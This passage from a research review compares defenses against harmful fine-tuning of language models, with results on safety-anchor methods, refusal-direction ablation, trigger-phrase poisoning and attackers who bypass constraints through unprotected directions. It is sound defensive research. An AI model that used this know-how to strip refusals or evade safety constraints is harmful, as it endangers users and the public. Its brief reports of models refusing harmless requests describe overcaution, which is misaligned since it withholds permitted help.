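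A high learning rate may explain AsFT's worst result. Ham and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SST-2 than for the other two tasks, and AsFT's harmful score was 56.4% on SST-2, compared with 26.0% on GSM8K and 24.0% on AG News. AsFT's penalty starts at zero and grows only as the weights move, so large early steps may do damage before the penalty is large enough to limit them. Safe LoRA, which corrects the update after training, scored 22.2% on SST-2. AsFT's SST-2 result conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that it tolerates a wider range of learning rates than defenses based on safety examples, since mixing in safety examples gave a harmful score of 17.6% in the SST-2 rerun.

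The number of epochs can also change the outcome. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their models after each of five epochs. Safety generally got worse in the first two and then improved, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. Du and colleagues, however, found that extra epochs made their models less safe. A comparison after a fixed number of epochs might therefore measure one method when it is least safe and another after it has recovered. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings by task accuracy on validation data before comparing safety, but the reruns use fixed schedules.

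*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) is a toolkit with shared datasets, defenses and measures. Using it would remove some of these differences, but researchers would still have to tune each method fairly.

### Simpler defenses in the same tests

The Llama 3 reruns include methods that don't protect any particular direction. SafeInstruct mixes 100 safety examples into the 1,000 training examples. LDIFS penalizes the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' internal representations. Buffer-and-Reinforce attaches a temporary adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests during training, so the model learns little from harmful examples. The provider then removes that adapter and adds another trained to restore refusals. The table shows harmful scores on GSM8K, averaged over three seeds. At a poison ratio of 1.00, the data contains no math problems.

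| Method | Ratio 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Accuracy at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 33.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 53.2% | 73.3% |
| AsFT | 21.1% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 68.4% |
| SafeInstruct | 7.9% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 74.0% | 69.4% |
| LDIFS | 16.6% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 17.6% | 74.1% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 76.6% |

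The original model had a harmful score of 19.2% and an accuracy of 62.8%. When the fine-tuning data was clean or lightly poisoned, adding safety examples worked better than either method based on the alignment direction, but this advantage was gone by a poison ratio of 0.30.

SafeInstruct looks much weaker in the AsFT paper, where it lowered the harmful score on Llama 2 and AG News only from 17.6% to 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues, who follow the AsFT setup and reuse its scores, set the number of safety examples at 10% of the number of harmful ones. With 100 harmful examples, that would be ten safety examples, a tenth of what Ham and colleagues used.

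LDIFS restrains change without singling out a safety direction, so it is close to the control that most papers on refusal and alignment directions lack. On this task it was both safer and more accurate than AsFT. But on Qwen3 4B its harmful score was 71.0%, about the same as LoRA's, and on AG News it lowered accuracy by 15 points. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 also increased the harmful score from 17.2% to 74.6%, although a stronger restraint should reduce it.

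### When a model is safe because it learned less

A defense that discarded the whole update would restore the original model's safety. The more the fine-tuning had taught the model, the worse this result would look. On Qwen2 7B, LoRA raised GSM8K accuracy from 49.0% to 66.4%. With Safe LoRA, accuracy was 50.4%, so the model kept 8% of the gain. AsFT kept 83% of the gain and had a lower harmful score.

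On Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning lowered math accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%. Safe LoRA scored 77.0%, the highest of any defense in the comparison. But the original model was just as accurate and had a lower harmful score (2.0%, compared with 6.0% for Safe LoRA), so the user would have done better not to fine-tune at all. A table of results should always include the original model, because readers can't see this if a defense is compared only with LoRA.

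In one extreme example, Ham and colleagues applied a projection like Safe LoRA's but used their refusal-restoring adapter to define the safe subspace. Only 0.0012% of the update's squared length remained along its original direction. The model ended with a harmful score of 18.0% and an accuracy of 63.3%, both almost unchanged from its starting values.

Comparing what remains of the gain with what remains of the damage gives a fairer picture:

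$$\text{gain kept}=\frac{a_{\text{defended}}-a_{\text{original}}}{a_{\text{LoRA}}-a_{\text{original}}},\qquad \text{damage kept}=\frac{h_{\text{defended}}-h_{\text{original}}}{h_{\text{LoRA}}-h_{\text{original}}}$$

In the ProCon tests on benign reasoning and dialogue data, Safe LoRA kept 64% of fine-tuning's gain in task accuracy and 66% of its rise in attack success. On GSM8K it kept 67% and 61%. If accuracy and attack success both changed in proportion to the size of the update, shrinking the whole update by a third would do about as well. Safe LoRA was more selective on the poisoned data, where it kept 91% of the accuracy gain and 53% of the rise in attack success.

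Fine-tuning methods can reduce harm without lowering task accuracy. On Llama 3 8B, Safe LoRA scored 73.3% on GSM8K, higher than both the original model and LoRA. It also beat both when the training data was clean, so the improvement can't come only from removing the effect of harmful examples. Part of the LoRA update may have been overfitting.

### What each method needs

| Method | Base-model weights | Data for the defense | Extra work |
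|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Yes | None | One correction after training |
| AsFT | Yes, in its standard form | None | A penalty at every step |
| GuardSpace | No | A few hundred harmful prompts | Building the projector once per model |
| ProCon | No | Harmful and harmless instructions, plus 1,000 safety examples in the full version | A reference pass and 2 to 16 warm-up epochs |
| RefusalGuard | No | Harmful and harmless prompts | Modules that edit hidden states whenever the model runs |
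| SafeGrad | No | 10 to 100 safety examples | A second gradient and a copy of the original model |
| SafeInstruct | No | About 100 safety examples | Slightly longer training |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | No | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests with answers | Training two adapters once per model |

Ham and colleagues measured training time and memory use on A100 GPUs. Ordinary LoRA training took 3.9 minutes and 39 GB of memory. Safe LoRA added 0.9 minutes, and SafeInstruct added 0.3. LDIFS took 7.2 minutes and 56 GB. AsFT took 203 minutes, about 52 times as long as LoRA, and used 119 GB, which is more than a single A100 has.

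The size of AsFT's projectors probably explains part of this. A projector on a matrix's outputs has one row and one column for each output. Ham and colleagues also trained adapters on the feed-forward matrices, and two of these in each layer of Llama 3 8B have 14,336 outputs. A projector for one of these matrices has about 206 million entries, so the 64 projectors across 32 layers take up 26 GB at two bytes per entry. Yang and colleagues' standard setup adapts only the attention layers' query and value matrices, so AsFT should need much less memory there.

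A fine-tuning service can reuse one-time setup work for many customers, which favors GuardSpace and Buffer-and-Reinforce. Someone adapting a single model might prefer Safe LoRA if the base weights are available, or safety examples if they aren't.

### What the comparisons leave out

Refusals of harmless requests are the most serious omission. The papers on ProCon, AsFT, GuardSpace and RefusalGuard don't report them. Neither do Ham and colleagues, who had reason to check because their refusal-restoring adapter learned to refuse everything until they added harmless requests to its training data. Task accuracy is a poor substitute, because a model can solve math problems well and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Even Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who argue for better measurement, used the 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark but left out its 250 safe ones, which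 exist to detect this problem. Measuring over-refusal isn't hard, and Ponkshe, Chhabra, Ruellan and their colleagues did it.

Long training runs are also rare. *RefusalGuard* describes its main test, which uses only ten harmful examples, as a controlled stress test. Yang and colleagues used up to 2,500 examples. Ham and colleagues used 7,000, but at that size they compared their method only with undefended training. Du and colleagues trained the longest but did not test AsFT or GuardSpace.

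Most of the tested models are small. The AsFT and GuardSpace tests use models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, RefusalGuard's largest has 14 billion, and Ham and colleagues' largest has 13 billion. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

ASCENT estimates which weight changes would most improve a safety score and divides them into perpendicular components. If the task update has a coefficient c along a component, ASCENT leaves it alone when c is positive, meaning it helps safety. When c is negative, it replaces it with

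$$\frac{c}{1+\lambda w^2}$$

where w is the component's importance and λ the strength of the protection. With λ = 12 and w = 0.5, a coefficient of −2 shrinks to −0.5, while +2 stays as it is. The symmetric penalties in ProCon and RefusalGuard would resist both. ASCENT also recomputes the components periodically and adds a small step toward safety each time. It lowered attack success by up to 35.5 points below the original model's level, which means that it works partly as additional safety training and not only as a constraint.

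All of these comparisons use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, rather than reinforcement learning. Some methods, such as ProCon, would need changes to work with reinforcement learning. ProCon's reference projections are computed for a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training, so a copy of the original model would have to process each one. Safe LoRA and GuardSpace constrain the weights and could run unchanged, but it is unknown whether they would preserve refusals, since reinforcement learning might update the weights differently.

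## What someone who knows the protected directions can do

Most tests of these defenses use harmful examples from fixed collections, so they measure how well a defense works against a customer who makes no effort to get around it. A more determined person may know which directions the defense protects, or may have the model's weights and train the model without the defense.

### Who controls the training

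A customer who uploads data to a fine-tuning service can't switch off a penalty or a projection, so all the methods described so far can work in this setting.

The customer may also know the anchor. If the provider fine-tunes an open model, no leak is needed, because anyone can download the weights and compute the refusal direction. They can also compute the alignment direction if the base weights are public. A customer who knows the anchor can use it to choose training data, but still can't edit the weight update.

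Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them without the constraint, so only the protection already in the weights remains. The same applies to a customer once their provider hands over the fine-tuned weights.

| Defense | Customer who uploads data | Customer who also knows the anchor | Someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCon, RefusalGuard, AsFT | Active, but the task loss can outweigh the penalty | Active, with no guarantee against data chosen for the purpose | Removable |
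| Safe LoRA | Active | Active, but keeps changes along the alignment directions | Removable |
| GuardSpace | Active | Limits changes on the recorded prompts, whatever the data | Removable |
| Vaccine, Booster, LoX | Present in the weights | Present in the weights | Present at first, but further training can wear them away |

This research usually assumes a provider who applies the constraint. *Safety Anchor*, for example, takes the point of view of a fine-tuning service but runs its tests on open models.

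### What a single protected direction leaves free

A penalty on one direction in a 4,096-dimensional hidden state leaves 4,095 directions free. *RefusalGuard* leaves 4,092 free if it protects four, by design, so that the model can still learn the task. Fine-tuning could therefore remove refusals through the free directions while the protected ones stay unchanged.

Whether someone who knows the protected directions can still remove refusal depends on how well those directions capture what refusal relies on. Suppose a model refuses whenever 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ is above 1, and a harmful request produces the hidden state (2, 1), which scores 2.2. Without a constraint, the shortest change that lowers the score to 1 has length 1.2. If a constraint holds h₁ at 2, h₂ has to fall from 1 to −1, a change of length 2. This constraint makes refusal harder to remove but doesn't prevent its removal. If the constraint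 protected the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead, no permitted change could lower the score.

The number of free directions therefore matters less than whether refusal depends on any of them. If the anchor captured everything that refusal depends on, all 4,095 free directions would be harmless. Real anchors probably miss something, since several directions influence refusal and drift can persist in layers without a penalty. Protecting more directions helps only up to a point, because safety and useful learning share many of the same directions.

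AsFT reverses the count by leaving only the alignment subspace free. That subspace includes the update that turns the aligned model back into its base model. A customer can't request that update directly, and it is an open question whether any training data would produce it despite the rest of the loss.

### Two propositions about free directions

*Safety Anchor* argues in an appendix that blocking particular directions can't work, because harmful updates exist almost everywhere in the weights. The argument uses the simplest kind of update, ΔW = baᵀ, where the vector a determines which inputs the update responds to and b determines what it adds to the output.

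The first proposition is that two such updates with independent random input directions are almost orthogonal. Their cosine is a product of two cosines:

$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\frac{a_1\cdot a_2}{\|a_1\|\|a_2\|}\cdot\frac{b_1\cdot b_2}{\|b_1\|\|b_2\|}$$

With 4,096 input dimensions, the first factor is typically about 1/64, so the product is small whatever b₁ and b₂ are. The researchers conclude that there is always another update outside the directions a defense has blocked.

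The second proposition is that the new update can still lower the loss on harmful answers. If G is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weight matrix, the gradient with respect to b is Ga. Unless G is zero, Ga is nonzero with probability one for a random a, so some small change in b lowers the loss.

All eight runs in the paper's random-direction trials ended with more than 65% of answers unsafe. The cosine similarities between the resulting updates were all below 0.01 in absolute value.

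The mathematics is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the researchers draw. One reason is that all those updates may have pushed hidden states in the same direction. Suppose two updates have input directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) and share the output direction b = (1, 0). Their cosine is zero, yet for the input (1, 1) each adds (1, 0) to the output. A penalty on that output direction would apply to both. ProCon and RefusalGuard constrain hidden states, so a new input direction alone isn't enough to evade them.

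The second proposition guarantees only that the loss can fall a little. A drop from 3.00 to 2.99 would satisfy it, and the model would probably still refuse. On average, a random direction of length 1 accounts for only 1/4,096 of the gradient's squared length. The researchers acknowledge that the result is local and rely on their trials for the rest. But they describe no active defense in those trials, so the trials don't show that harmful updates can get past a working constraint, only that they are easy to find when nothing blocks them.

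The researchers extend the argument to defended models by pointing out that a defense usually blocks far fewer directions than it leaves free. This isn't enough, because the gradient may lie entirely within the blocked part. Suppose a harmful prompt activates only the first of a layer's two inputs:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Ga=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

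If the defense blocks the first input, half of the input space is still free, but no update there lowers the loss on this prompt. GuardSpace is designed to do the same for the prompts it records, though not for every new prompt or later word of an answer. So an update along a free direction can produce the harmful behavior in some cases but not all.

Two other experiments in the paper kept a constraint active during harmful training. In one, a penalty held the weights close to the aligned model. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the aligned weights hardly changed (from 0.90 to 0.88). Ordinary training on movie reviews moved the weights more than twice as far. In the other experiment, a penalty limited the drift of hidden states in all layers. Unsafe answers rose from 12% to 59% while the drift stayed nearly constant. These results are good evidence against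 relying on the total size of a change. They are weaker evidence about constraints on particular directions, which neither experiment tested.

### Anchoring the last hidden state

Instead of listing directions to block, the researchers look for a point that every harmful answer has to pass through. They choose the last hidden state, from which the model computes the score of each possible next token t:

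$$\text{score}(t)=h^\top w_t$$

Here w_t is a fixed vector for the token. However the earlier weights change, they can affect the next token only through h. The proposed defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), runs a few harmful requests through the aligned model and stores the last hidden state for each. During fine-tuning it penalizes any departure from the stored values:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|h(x_k)-h_{\text{original}}(x_k)\right\|^2$$

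The x_k are the K stored requests, and the main tests use eight. Suppose only two tokens are possible. One has w = (1, 0) and starts a refusal, and the other has w = (0, 1) and starts a compliant answer. The state (3, 1) gives the refusal token a probability of 88%. If fine-tuning moves the state to (1, 3), that probability falls to 12% and the penalty is 8λ.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with a poison ratio of 0.10. DeepAlign is the method mentioned earlier that limits changes to an answer's first few tokens. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe answers, and the AlpacaEval accuracy is a win rate against a reference model.

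| Data | Harmful score: no defense | DeepAlign | SBR | Accuracy: no defense | DeepAlign | SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.8% | 25.9% | 5.8% | 94.6% | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| AG News | 69.7% | 30.1% | 5.1% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| GSM8K | 71.1% | 20.7% | 5.6% | 82.8% | 88.0% | 82.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 74.2% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% | 45.8% |

Lisa, Vaccine and Booster had average harmful scores between 52% and 63%. When the poison ratio rose to 0.30 on SST-2, SBR's score stayed at 7.3% for Llama, 6.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 10.3% for Gemma 1.1 7B. The baselines for Qwen are less reliable because three of the four Vaccine scores, and the reported average, are identical to those for Llama, which looks like a copying error.

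SBR also remained effective over 50 passes through the data, while the other defenses in that test failed within about ten. This matters for fine-tuning services because the number of passes is one of the few settings customers may be able to choose.

With SBR's penalty on the last layer, the harmful score was 5.8%. With the same penalty on a single earlier layer, it ranged from 76.8% at layer 2 to 55.9% at layer 30. Du and colleagues found the opposite with ProCon, which worked much better on all layers than on the last one alone. But ProCon holds one coordinate of the hidden state in place on the customer's training answers, whereas SBR holds the whole state in place on harmful requests. The choice of layer therefore can't be the only reason SBR works.

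A single stored request was enough to lower the harmful score on SST-2 to about 6%. The researchers explain that other harmful requests produce last hidden states close to that of the stored request, at an average distance of 2.5, compared with 6.8 for benign inputs. But the benign inputs were movie-review prompts, which differ from harmful questions in format as well as content. Harmless questions with alarming words would be a fairer comparison and would also show whether SBR makes the model refuse too often, which the tests don't measure.

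The penalty constrains only the state from which the model chooses the first token of its answer, so the word "bottleneck" overstates its reach. Later tokens also depend on values that earlier layers compute, and fine-tuning can change those values. The low harmful scores suggest that a refusal at the start was usually enough to prevent a harmful answer in these tests.

### Whether the tests anticipated an informed customer

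Du and colleagues used 100 examples that would be harmful for any model and did not depend on ProCon's refusal direction. *RefusalGuard* also describes a ten-example test, but does not mention choosing the examples with the refusal cone in mind.

Yang and colleagues tested AsFT more widely, with four harmful datasets, up to 60% harmful data and two kinds of jailbreak prompt. All four datasets already existed, and none was designed around the alignment direction. Even so, AsFT's harmful score on AG News ranged from 1.6% to 14.4%, depending on the dataset. Examples selected to defeat the method could well do more damage than any of these datasets.

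In their GuardSpace tests, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data but not its design. The projector still gives some reason for confidence, because it limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's behavior on the recorded prompts, whatever the training data. A customer who knows the protected directions would gain most on requests that the recorded prompts cover poorly.

One test of SBR used a customer whose data taught the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a hidden trigger phrase. Without a defense, 65.7% of answers to requests with the trigger were unsafe, compared with 4.7% with SBR, 16.9% with DeepAlign and 67.2% with Vaccine. This is a harder test than a fixed set of harmful answers, but the customer still didn't tailor the data to the requests SBR had stored. A provider could make knowing those requests less useful by drawing new ones for each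 job, since randomly chosen requests worked well in repeated runs.

There is therefore little evidence about customers who know the anchor. Some newer work tests more adaptable attackers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, includes attackers who change the training settings, the loss or the order of the data.

### When the attack is refitted to the defense

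A study of a related defense shows how much a fixed test can mislead. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026) tried to make refusal depend less on a single direction. It trained Llama 3.2 1B to bring its average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests together while keeping its outputs close to the original model's. The matched model looked promising. It refused 95.2% of harmful requests and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 98.2% and 7.8% for the original, and its general knowledge was unchanged.

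The researchers then measured how many directions someone with access to the hidden states would have to remove before the refusal rate on harmful requests clearly fell below 30%. They refitted the directions to each model. One version of the search comes from earlier work and covers only part of the model, and a broader version covers all layers.

| Search | Original model | Matched model |
|---|---|---|
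| Partial | 4 | 11 |
| All layers | More than 20 | 3 |
| Better of the two for the attacker | 4 | 3 |

The matched model was slightly weaker against an attacker who can use whichever search works better. Matching nearly tripled the number of directions when measured by the partial search alone, but the model's refusals seem to have come to depend on layers which that search skips.

A third attack, which optimized four directions against each model, had a similar result. The matched model refused 22.2% of harmful requests, while the original refused 31.2%. With 500 requests per model, that gap is about three times the sampling error. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, matching gave no advantage even in the partial search. However, the matched model again looked much stronger than the original when Merchan and colleagues reused the Llama directions on requests from other benchmarks without refitting them.

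They also tested a method that trains the model to keep refusing while its refusal directions are missing. After one pass of this training, the refusal rate stayed above 30% in every optimized attack they tried. However, the model also refused 23.8% of harmless requests before any attack.

The models are small, most versions were trained only once, and the attacks edit hidden states directly instead of fine-tuning around a constraint, so the study doesn't test ProCon or RefusalGuard. It does show that a defense can move refusal to where one measurement no longer detects it without making it harder to remove. A fair test of an anchor would likewise need new data designed for each defended model.

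### When nothing enforces the constraint

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen defenses that developers can apply before release, including Vaccine, T-Vaccine, Booster and LoX. They argue that all fifteen prepare for a limited attacker, the weakness already described for Vaccine and Booster. The developer must commit to a defense first, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

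They tested six of the defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, on four models with three training configurations, and measured harmfulness as harmful training continued. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release. That count includes increases of any size, so the average increase, 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, is more informative. In the most aggressive runs on Llama 3.1 8B, all six defended models ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

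One of the defenses, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on the model Zephyr 7B. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which makes it less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that these defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. They also cite earlier work in which changes as small as a new random seed overturned the published results for two hardening methods.

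Another approach is to accept that refusals will be lost and make the model less useful afterward. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give subtly wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone removes their refusals. In seven of eight models, 51% to 90% of those answers contained an error serious enough to make the answer fail.
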